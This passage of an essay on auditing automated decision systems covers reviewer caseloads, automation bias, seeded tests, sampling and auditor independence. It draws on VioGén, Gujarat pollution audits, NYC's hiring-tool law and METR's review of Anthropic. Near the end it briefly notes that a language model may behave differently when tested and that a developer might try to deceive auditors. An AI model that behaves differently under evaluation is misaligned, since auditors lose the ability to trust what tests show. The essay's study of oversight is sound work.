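These two effects can occur in the same office. Day to day, a reviewer is safer if she agrees with the flag, because her manager will not question that decision. If a newspaper later reports that the office cut off hundreds of people with valid claims, the director can point out that a reviewer with full authority to override the flag signed every rejection. The reviewer then takes the blame for a pattern that her targets and workload made likely. Elish's account rests on historical cases and does not show how often this happens.

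### The time budget

The office's four reviewers have 120 hours a week between them. With 200 flagged claims a week, they have 36 minutes for each, enough to read the file and perhaps call the claimant. Suppose the office lowers the score at which the system flags a claim, hoping to catch the 20 invalid claims the system misses, and the system then flags 1,000 claims a week. The reviewers would have only 7.2 minutes for each.

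They also have more mistakes to find. Only 100 of the 10,000 claims are invalid, so at least 900 of the 1,000 flags must be wrong. If the reviewers still upheld 30% of the wrong flags, at least 270 people a week would lose payments they were entitled to, compared with 36 before. With a fifth of the time per claim, the reviewers would probably do worse.

Paperwork takes part of the time. The table shows how many minutes are left to examine each claim under different rules about written reasons, if reviewers correctly override every wrong flag and the system catches all 100 invalid claims at the higher volume.

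| Rule about reasons | 200 flags | 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasons | 36 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| Six minutes of writing for each override, none for upholding | 32.4 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Six minutes of writing for every decision | 30 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| One minute of writing for every decision | 35 minutes | 6.2 minutes |

A duty to explain only overrides is a minor burden at 200 flags, but at 1,000 it takes three-quarters of the reviewers' week. They can get that time back only by overriding less, so they have a reason to agree with the system even if nobody tells them to. The table also shows that requiring the same long explanation for every decision would make the shortage of time worse, so a fair rule about reasons needs a manageable caseload or a short form. People who approve AI agents' actions all day can face a similar shortage of time and attention.

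### What could an organisation change?

The most direct remedy is to limit the caseload. To keep 36 minutes per claim at 1,000 flags, the office would need 20 reviewers. If it can afford only four, it should raise the score needed for a flag until the system produces about 200, and accept that it will miss some invalid claims. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people found nearly all of an automated system's faults when monitoring it was their only task, but missed many when they had two other tasks at the same time. The Polish interviews also suggest that hurried staff leave the system's results unchanged. Neither source gives a safe number of minutes per claim, so the office would have to test how accuracy changes with caseload. If it can't give reviewers enough time, it could follow the EDPS's suggestion that deployers presume a system to be automated when their staff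 rely heavily on its recommendations.

An organisation should also ask reviewers for a reason whether they accept or override the output. One line would be enough if it named the evidence, such as "March payslip shows three months' pay" or "Employer confirms income above the limit". A reviewer who upheld a flag without opening the file would then have nothing truthful to write. An experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000 gives some support for this. People flew a simulated aircraft with help from an automated aid, and those who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than those who did not. It therefore seems to matter what people have to justify. The Polish and British rules make staff justify disagreeing with the output, rather than the accuracy of their decisions.

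The experiment did not compare requiring reasons for only one decision with requiring them for both, and busy reviewers could fall back on stock phrases. The benefits office could make that comparison by requiring reasons for accepting or overriding the output in a random half of cases, and only for overriding it in the rest.

Reviewers should face no penalty for a good-faith override, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. An override is in good faith if the reviewer examined the evidence, recorded it and had no improper motive. The office would also have to drop any target for agreeing with the system. Albright's estimate is the best evidence that protecting reviewers from penalties could matter, since judges changed their decisions when a recommendation changed who would share the blame. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential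 system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and they have sent in many reports. This shows that people are more open about mistakes when they have less to fear, but it doesn't show that they make fewer mistakes.

Protecting overrides is not enough if reviewers can still uphold flags carelessly. In the formula above, the office can lower the threshold by reducing A, the trouble from a wrong approval, or by raising R, the trouble from a wrong rejection. It could raise R by re-examining some rejections whether or not anyone appeals. An auditor could also use these checks to tell whether a reviewer who rarely overrides has good reason to agree, which the override rate alone would not reveal.

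When something goes wrong, the office should ask what made the mistake likely before it asks who made it. Suppose four reviewers wrongly reject 36 cases in one week. If each made about nine of the mistakes, the cause probably lies in something they share, such as the time limit or the information on the screen, and blaming one reviewer would leave the other three making the same mistakes. If one reviewer made 24, the office should look at her training and caseload as well.

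Robodebt shows the value of such an inquiry, because the Royal Commission examined decisions by ministers and senior officials that no review of individual debts would have reached. It also shows the disadvantage of waiting, since the Commission reported more than three years after the government had stopped the averaging. There is little direct evidence that organisations with this kind of inquiry have more accurate reviewers. Looking for causes should also not excuse everyone, since a manager who sets a target knowing that staff can meet it only by ignoring evidence is one of the causes.

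### Would easier overrides let in prejudice?

If reviewers face no consequences for overriding a system, they may do so for bad reasons. In an earlier paper on Kentucky (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants with moderate risk scores than for similar white defendants. In Poland, a counsellor described making sure that homeless people ended up in the third group, which received almost no help, whatever the tool's result. The ministry had told staff in its training materials that they could change a result if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers, which invited staff to act on first impressions.

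But prejudiced reviewers can do as much harm by agreeing with the system as by overriding it. In the benefits office, 80 of the wrong flags are on claims from self-employed people and 40 are on other claims. Suppose the reviewers distrust the self-employed, and uphold 40 of those 80 flags but only four of the other 40. All 44 wrongful rejections come from agreeing with the system. If the office requires reasons only for overrides, it will have a written explanation for each of the 76 wrong flags that the reviewers corrected, but none for these 44 rejections.

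Discouraging overrides also prevents good ones, such as those that helped narrow the racial gap in Allegheny County. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason when they departed from the recommendation, but this evidently did not keep bias out of their decisions. Short reasons can hide prejudice as easily as reveal it, so to find it the office would have to compare how its reviewers treat similar claims from different groups, including claims where they agreed with the flag.

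An organisation could instead base the extra check on the harm a decision does. At the benefits office, an override always helps the claimant, while in Kentucky an override of the lenient recommendation could put someone in jail. Requiring a second opinion on every override would protect the defendant but make it harder to help the claimant. If the office required a second opinion on every rejection, its reviewers would have 116 a week to check. At 15 minutes each, these would take 29 of their 120 hours and leave about 27 minutes for the first reading of each flagged claim. As in the market trader's case, the second reader should see neither the flag nor the first decision.

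## What should a periodic audit check, and how often?

An office that has limited its reviewers' caseload and protected their overrides still has to check whether its decisions are right. Auditors who look only at the final decisions can miss the cause of a problem. Suppose two offices each wrongly reject 36 valid claims a week. At the first, the system wrongly flags 120 valid claims and the reviewers correct 84 of them. At the second, the system wrongly flags only 36 and the reviewers correct none. The first office needs a better system and the second needs better review. The second is also at greater risk, because if its system starts to flag 120 valid claims a week, its reviewers will reject all of them.

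Auditors have to examine both the system's outputs and how people review them. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect to test a system if they expect people to catch its faults. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. The providers relied on oncologists to notice the unsafe recommendations, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them.

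### Measuring the system

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right. The false-positive rate is the share of valid claims that it wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of invalid claims that it misses. Auditors should calculate all three for each group that the system might treat differently. The table shows these figures by group for the benefits office, assuming that five of the 20 invalid claims the system misses each week come from self-employed people.

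| Measure | Self-employed | Others | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a week | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| False-positive rate | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Accuracy is similar for the two groups, but the false-positive rate is eight times as high for the self-employed. The false-negative rates, which the office could not have learnt from its flags, show that the system finds 80% of invalid claims in both groups. The extra wrong flags on self-employed people therefore bring no better detection.

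The false-negative rate is the hardest of these to measure, because so few unflagged claims are invalid. A random sample of 300 will more likely than not contain none. But when a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 1%, or 98 missed claims a week. Auditors can find more missed claims by taking more of the sample from claims that scored just below the flagging threshold, as long as they adjust for this when they calculate the rate.

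Auditors also need to look for drift, a change over time in how well the system performs. Drift can occur even if nobody alters the software, for example when a new kind of work changes how claimants get paid. It is hard to see in small samples. If 60% of flags are wrong and the office re-examines 40 flags a week, the weekly result will usually fall between 45% and 75% by chance. A rise to 70% would not stand out in one week's results, but it would in eight weeks' results combined.

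### Measuring the reviewers

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, since the software records every override, but auditors can't interpret it without knowing how many flags were wrong. In the benefits office, a rate of 5% would mean 10 overrides a week. Even if all 10 were right, the reviewers would have corrected only 10 of the 120 wrong flags, or 8%. But in an office where only 10 of the 200 flags were wrong, the same 5% could mean the reviewers had corrected every mistake.

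A high override rate can mislead too. The table compares the reviewers from the earlier examples, who override 84 flags a week, with reviewers who override 84 at random and reviewers who override only 10.

| Reviewers | Override rate | Share of overrides that are right | Share of wrong flags corrected | Invalid claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the earlier examples | 42% | 100% | 70% | 0 |
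| Overriding at random | 42% | 60% | 42% | about 34 |
| Overriding 10 flags, all correctly | 5% | 100% | 8% | 0 |

No single measure is enough for an audit. Reviewers who override only the most obvious mistakes can be right every time and still leave other wrong flags uncorrected, so auditors need to report the share of overrides that are right together with the share of wrong flags that reviewers corrected.

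The same problem affects comparisons between groups. In the earlier example of prejudiced reviewers, each group has 100 flags. The reviewers corrected 40 of the 80 wrong flags on self-employed people (50%) and 36 of the 40 wrong flags on others (90%). Yet they seem to favour the self-employed slightly if auditors look only at the override rates, which are 40% and 36% of all flags. To find out whether overrides favour a group, auditors have to compare how reviewers treat wrong flags in each group and, separately, how they treat correct flags.

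Time per case is a useful warning sign. The software can log how long each decision takes and which records the reviewer opens. If a reviewer upholds a flag in 40 seconds without opening the payslip, she cannot have checked it. But a reviewer may settle an easy claim quickly and correctly, or leave a file open over lunch, so a time log cannot replace checking the decisions themselves.

Most of these measures require someone to establish the right answer, such as a senior colleague who reassesses claims without seeing the flag or the first decision. Her mistakes will distort the results. If 10% of decisions are wrong and she misjudges 5% of the claims she checks, she will report an error rate of about 14%.

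### Fifty planted errors

Seeded tests avoid this difficulty because the auditor knows the answer in advance. Suppose an auditor adds 50 invented claims to the reviewers' work over three months, all valid but wrongly flagged, and the reviewers catch 20 of the errors. Their catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%, which means roughly that true catch rates in that range are compatible with the result.

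This range is precise enough to act on, because even a rate at the top of it would leave 55 valid claims a week wrongly rejected if the reviewers did equally well on real claims. The auditor could not use the results to rank the four reviewers, however. Each would have had about 12 tests, and a reviewer who caught five of 12 could have a true rate anywhere between 19% and 68%. Measuring the whole team's rate to within five percentage points would require about 370 tests, which would take up nearly two weeks of all four reviewers' time.

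The auditor should also plant some invalid claims with correct flags. Otherwise, a reviewer who overrode every flag without reading it would get a perfect score.

Reviewers may do better on planted errors than on the system's real ones. To check this, Ghanem proposes a ratio designed for software testing. It is the share of the system's own errors that a checker misses, divided by the share of independently planted errors that it misses. A ratio of 1 means the checker does equally well on both, and a higher ratio means it misses a larger share of the system's own errors than of the planted ones.

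Suppose the reviewers who caught 40% of the planted errors have an override rate of 5%. They miss 60% of the planted errors but at least 92% of the real ones, a ratio of at least 1.5. The planted errors may have been too easy, or the reviewers may have recognised them as tests or may share the system's blind spots. The seeded test makes their work look better than it is, and the auditor could discover this only by re-examining real claims as well.

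### The audit of VioGén

Spain's Interior Ministry has run the VioGén system since 2007 to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer fills in a form, and the system rates the risk of further violence. The rating determines how much protection the police give the woman.

Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, offered to audit the system from the inside, confidentially and for free. The ministry did not approve the proposal in 2018, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Eticas therefore worked without the code or the ministry's data. It used interviews and public records on 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners, and collaborated with a foundation that works with survivors (*The External Audit of the VioGén System*, 2022).

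The audit is best known for reporting that police kept the system's rating in 95% of cases. Eticas concluded that officers were leaving the decision to the system. Eticas did not measure the figure, which comes from 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. *La diligencia policial de valoración del riesgo de violencia de género* (Sánchez López, 2019) lists that work as an unpublished doctoral thesis. In one passage, Eticas also describes the figure as 95% of officers rather than of cases, which would mean something different.

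If the figure is right, the system's rating nearly always decided the level of protection at that time. The figure doesn't show whether officers thought about the ratings, partly because the rules allowed them only to raise a rating. An officer who considered a rating too high had to keep it, and this would appear in the statistics as acceptance.

Another study suggests how often officers should have raised a rating. In that study, described in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), researchers followed 407 cases for three months and recorded whether the woman made a new report against the same man.

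| System's rating | New report | No new report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some risk | 17 | 179 | 196 |
| No appreciable risk | 3 | 208 | 211 |

Officers with perfect foresight would have raised only three of the 211 lowest ratings, so even perfect reviewers might have kept well over 95% of the system's results. The 95% figure therefore can't show whether officers reviewed the results carefully or not at all. It is also almost no help in judging whether officers would have noticed those three women, who most needed a second judgement.

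Auditors also cannot count all 179 women without a new report as mistaken predictions. Some may have suffered unreported violence, and protection may have kept others safe. Martínez Garay cites a later study in which 13.6% of women with police protection suffered repeat violence, compared with 38.7% in a group of 194 without it. The researchers formed that group from cases that the police had closed and later reopened after a new report, which probably exaggerates the difference. Still, when a decision changes the outcome, auditors cannot judge the prediction by that outcome alone.

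Outsiders also could not use the ministry's records to measure errors by group. Martínez Garay's team, which completed most of its work in 2022, asked the ministry for data. The first sample had no information on repeat violence, and the second had only a rough substitute for it. In one file, more than 70% of cases had no country recorded for the woman or the man. The team found signs in public data that the system protected women born abroad less well, but warned that the evidence was incomplete. By contrast, Catalonia publishes anonymised data on RisCanvi, a tool that estimates risks among prisoners, so that outsiders can check its results.

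Eticas could also have examined drift more closely. Its report describes the distribution of ratings as stable, but its own table shows that the share of active cases with the lowest rating fell from 68% in 2015 to 45% in 2021, while the share rated medium rose from 6% to 12%. The cases may have become more serious, or the ministry's revisions of the form may have changed the ratings.

The official rules have changed since the audit. A new version, VioGén-2, came into use in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. New instructions for police took effect on 30 June 2025. Under the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the rating of no appreciable risk no longer exists, and the lowest of the four remaining levels is "low". The ministry explained that some women with the old rating had later suffered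 serious attacks. The instructions give the officer the final decision, but officers can still only raise a rating. An acceptance rate calculated today would therefore be as hard to interpret as the one from 2014. Auditors would also have to allow for the new labels when comparing ratings from before and after the change.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose auditors at the benefits office want to know whether the final decisions on flagged claims are less accurate for one group than for another. They would like to be able to detect error rates of 10% and 15%. They also want 80% power, meaning that if the gap is real, they have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. The number of cases they need in each group is roughly

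n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

Of the 200 weekly flags, 100 are for self-employed people and 100 are for others. If the office re-examines every flag, it will have enough cases after 7 weeks. With a 10% sample, it will get only 10 cases per group each week and need 68 weeks. Both methods require 1,360 re-examinations, or 816 hours at 36 minutes each, so the smaller sample only spreads the work over more weeks.

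An annual audit based on the 10% sample would have only 520 cases per group and would miss the gap about three times in ten. If the auditors instead pulled 50 files from each group once a year, they would miss it nearly nine times in ten. They might then report no significant difference between the groups, and managers might read this as proof that there was none.

The office should therefore collect its sample throughout the year, and the auditors should state the smallest gap they could have detected. Larger gaps can be detected with fewer cases. In the earlier examples, the final decisions are wrong for 24% of flagged self-employed people and 12% of the others. About 160 cases per group would be enough to detect this gap, and a 10% sample would provide them in 16 weeks. If the five offices that share a risk officer use the same system, they could combine their samples to get 680 cases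 per group after 14 weeks.

Combining samples will not help much with small groups. If a minority accounted for 2% of the flags, a 10% sample from one office would include one of their claims every two or three weeks, and collecting 680 cases would take more than 30 years. Auditors would do better to re-examine all of that group's flags and look for large differences. They could also run pairs of invented claims through the system, as the risk officer did to find the fault with uneven income. This would test the system, but it would test the reviewers only if they also had to decide the invented claims.

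A random sample can also miss rare but very serious mistakes. If one rejection in 1,000 leaves a family without food, an auditor who reads 500 files will probably not see one. The office should review every decision it knows has caused serious harm, but keep these cases out of the random sample so they do not distort the error rate. Similarly, a specialised police unit must add a report to VioGén after every killing or attempted killing.

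### Fixed dates or triggers?

When audits have fixed dates, nobody has to suspect a problem before the auditors come, so they may discover a fault that has gone unnoticed for years. But if the fault with self-employed people's claims began just after an annual audit and caused 24 wrongful rejections a week, about 1,250 people could lose payments before the next one. Staff who know the date can also take more care in the weeks beforehand.

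An event can start an audit sooner. Three kinds are especially useful.

The office should test each model update before anyone relies on the new version. It could keep 1,000 old claims that it has investigated thoroughly, run the old and new versions on them and examine every claim on which the two disagree. It should add new claims regularly, since the old ones may not resemble current claims. Updates can trigger tests only if the provider has to announce them.

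Signs of drift can trigger an audit before anyone knows whether the decisions are wrong. If the system normally flags about 200 claims a week, the office could investigate whenever the number falls below 160 or rises above 240, limits it would rarely cross by chance. But the number could stay at 200 while the system began to flag the wrong people, so the office would also have to monitor the re-examined sample and the figures for each group.

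Complaints can reveal problems that the office has not thought to measure. Six wrongly rejected claimants win an appeal in a typical week. If the office starts an inquiry whenever 12 or more win in one week, it can expect about one false alarm a year. However, most wrongly rejected claimants never appeal, so complaints are a poor guide to who suffers most.

Triggers fail when nobody notices the event or when a manager can explain it away. The heart-sound trial suggests that an office cannot depend on reviewers to report problems. It should write down the thresholds in advance and give the risk officer, rather than the head of claims, the power to start an audit.

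The rules for VioGén combine fixed deadlines and triggers, though they apply to individual women's cases rather than to audits of the system. Police must reassess a woman at extreme risk within 72 hours, at high risk within seven days and at medium risk within 30 days. At low risk, they have 60 days if a court order protects her and 90 if not. A new report or a breach of a court order triggers a new assessment at any time.

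Audits could follow the same pattern, with shorter intervals for systems that can do more harm. US bank regulators have dropped their annual minimum, but an office that can cut off people's income would be safer keeping one. The benefits office could re-examine 20 flags a week, which would take a colleague 12 hours. The risk officer could study the results monthly, and outside auditors could check the whole arrangement once a year, or sooner after a trigger. This schedule is based on the arithmetic above rather than on a trial comparing schedules. The office should change it if faults keep going unnoticed between audits.

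### What should happen after an audit?

An audit helps only if the office acts on its findings. Each finding needs a deadline, a person with the authority to make a change, and a test of whether the change worked. The right change depends on what caused the problem.

| Finding | Likely change | Test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The system wrongly flags one group far more often | Suspend those flags until the provider repairs the system | Compare false-positive rates on stored and new claims |
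| Reviewers miss one kind of error even when they have time | Train them on that error, or show them the missing records | Plant new errors of the same kind |
| Reviewers miss more errors in busy weeks | Raise the score needed for a flag, or hire reviewers | Compare catch rates at the new caseload |
| Reviewers correct errors but managers reverse them | Take that power away from the managers | Follow a sample of overrides through to payment |

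Training will not give a reviewer with seven minutes per claim enough time to read the file, but it is often the most tempting response because it is the cheapest. Before recommending anything, auditors can help separate these causes by comparing catch rates in quiet and busy weeks.

The follow-up test also has to be large enough to distinguish improvement from chance. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors before training and 25 of 50 after, chance could easily explain the difference. Catching 35 of 50 after training (95% confidence interval 56% to 81%) would be strong evidence of improvement. The auditor must use new planted errors, because reviewers may remember the old ones.

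Sometimes the right response to an audit is to stop using the system. Spain's National Police used a tool called VeriPol to identify false robbery reports. Martínez Garay's team found serious deficiencies in it, including the assumption that 57% of reports of violent robbery were false. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), police using VeriPol and other means found only 2,338 of the 49,702 reports they analysed in 2019 to be false, or about 5%. The police later abandoned the tool, though not necessarily because of the team's findings. Their use of it had already fallen to 3,762 reports in 2022.

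Repairing the system does not help the people it has already harmed. In a typical week, a 10% sample at the benefits office would turn up about four of the 36 wrongful rejections. The office would pay those four claimants, but the other 32 would still be without their money. If the four have something in common, such as uneven income, the office should examine every rejected claim with the same feature, going back to when the fault began.

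## Who should audit, and what keeps auditors independent?

An auditor who finds that a benefits office rejects 36 valid claims a week still has to report that number. If the head of claims chose her, pays her and decides whether to hire her again, she has a reason to judge every unclear file in the office's favour. An auditor without those ties could report more freely, but she might not get access to the files.

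### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | What they can usually see | What a critical report could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Records, systems and staff, all year round | Promotion, budget, good relations with colleagues |
| Firm hired by the organisation | Whatever the contract covers | Repeat business from this client and from others who want a lenient auditor |
| Public body | Whatever the law allows it to demand | No fees, but possibly political support or funding |
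| Outside researchers and journalists | Public records, interviews, leaks, and the system itself if anyone can use it | Future cooperation, and legal costs if the organisation sues |

Reporting to the board protects an internal auditor from the head of claims, but not from a board that also wants the savings. Outside auditors are freer to criticise but have less information. Eticas, for example, could criticise Spain's VioGén system without risking a contract, but had to work without the ministry's data.

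A public auditor can often insist on seeing records, but one who starts from a list of AI tools that agencies have reported themselves will miss any tool an agency leaves off. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the New York State Comptroller criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

In the second arrangement in the table, the organisation picks and pays its own auditor. This is normal in financial accounting, food safety and many other fields. There is also better evidence about what goes wrong with this arrangement than with the others.

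### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires an auditor, who should visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator to test whether different rules would make auditors report more honestly.

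The old system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could lose their licence for false reports. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, a limit similar to the fixed terms that Laux recommends. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

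The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the study's 473 factories to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. In the first group, they assigned auditors at random, so a factory could not choose its auditor or dismiss one it disliked. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by these repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

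To compare the two groups, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some factories under the old rules. At these factories, 29% of the audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it, where a reading was less likely to attract attention. The new rules reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors' readings under the old rules were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the repeat readings, and the new rules closed 50% to 70% of that gap.

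In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same firms' work in the two groups, so it did not come from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mainly because the dirtiest factories had cut their emissions. These factories had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. A truthful audit of an AI system might change much less if nobody had comparable power to act on its findings.

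Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, repeat readings alone would give auditors little incentive to be accurate if they still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

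The new rules did little to stop factories from avoiding audits altogether. Each year, about three in ten factories under the new rules submitted no report, and this share did not differ significantly from that under the old rules.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again ten days later with the same equipment, but two careful people may disagree about whether a benefits claim is valid. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms to choose from, but few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, so random assignment might mean choosing between two or three. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

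The five benefits offices that share a risk officer could still copy much of the design. They could pay into a common fund, draw an auditor by lot and have a second examiner repeat part of the work. Suppose the auditor re-examines 500 decisions on flagged claims and reports only 40 of the 90 mistakes. If the second examiner rechecks a random 100 of the same files, she will find about 18 mistakes where the auditor reported about eight. Ten disagreements that all favour the office would be hard to explain by chance. The check would take 60 hours at 36 minutes per file.

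### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the main test of compulsory audits for hiring tools. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The employer or the tool's vendor normally hires the auditor.

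The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to do anything about a low one. The calculation also leaves out the decisions of the people who use the tool, so an employer could publish a good ratio even if its recruiters rejected most of the women the tool recommended.

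Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

A missing report may mean that an employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or is ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered and do not have to publish their reasoning.

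Employers have a lot of room to decide that the law does not cover their tools. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's rules limit "substantially assist" to three situations: the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, it is the most important factor, or the employer uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the 2024 study, said this gave employers "almost unlimited discretion", according to NYSSCPA (2024), the state's society of accountants. An earlier draft of the rules would have covered most of these tools.

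According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, an employer can properly say that the law does not apply if it makes sure that human managers play the predominant role in its decisions. The exemption would make sense if managers judged each applicant for themselves, but a recruiter who sees both a score and a CV might follow the score 99 times out of 100, and her employer could still describe the score as one factor among several. Checking that description would require measuring how she handles the tool's mistakes, which no one has to do for a tool that the employer considers exempt. The employer can therefore avoid an audit even if the human reviewer has little influence on its decisions.

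Employers also had little reason to fear penalties. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, although each day can count as a separate violation. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the city had taken no enforcement action by September 2024, more than a year after the law took effect. Some employers had stopped using the tools anyway. Publishing a low ratio, by contrast, may give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim.

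In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". According to the employment website Employsome, the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

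Those 32 companies are too few to estimate how many employers break the law, but they are a good check on the department's work. As in Gujarat, a second party repeated the work and got a very different answer. The Comptroller could do this because the department had no say in who audited it.

A better hotline would solve only part of the problem. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often do not know that an AI tool has screened them, so they do not know to complain. The consultants Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. The department can search for violations more actively, but it cannot close the exemption for tools with a human decision-maker without a change to the rules or the law.

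### What different levels of access reveal

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules for Local Law 144 leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool and produce reports that are not comparable.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes what different kinds of access allow. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. "White-box" access also covers the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learnt in training) and the calculations it makes for each input. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. The table applies these distinctions to the benefits office.

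| Access | What the auditor could find | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The system flags more claims with uneven monthly income | Why it does so, and any fault that the auditor does not think to test |
| Model internals | The system gives a large weight to each claimant's highest monthly payment | Whether the provider knew, and how reviewers respond |
| Documents and staff | The provider left market traders out of its training data and ignored a complaint about it | Anything that nobody wrote down or will admit |

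An auditor can learn a lot about a simple screening system by querying it, as the benefits office's risk officer did, but queries are less informative with a large language model. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, it may be unable to, or it may be able to but trained to refuse. An auditor who can retrain a copy to stop refusing can find out which. Queries can also mislead if a model behaves differently when tested.

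Auditors who have access to a model's internals still need the other kinds of access. An auditor could study the weights for months without learning that the developer had trained the model on the test questions, which a single email might reveal. Documents record what the developer believes about the model, but the auditor has to test the model to find out whether the developer is right.

In 2026 the discussion turned to audits of whole companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from short audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside the leading companies with access like that of employees. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown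 calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of this discussion of auditing is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She would have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the conclusions and see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the company. Her approach and auditing need similar access, but hers leaves much less room for secrecy about the results.

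### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had less access in its earlier reviews of Anthropic's work. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-assisted research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on an internal version of the company's next report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but did neither.

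The next assessment was much more thorough. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing part of the research. If each model helps to build the next, models could improve faster than people can check the results.

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment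 and workspace.

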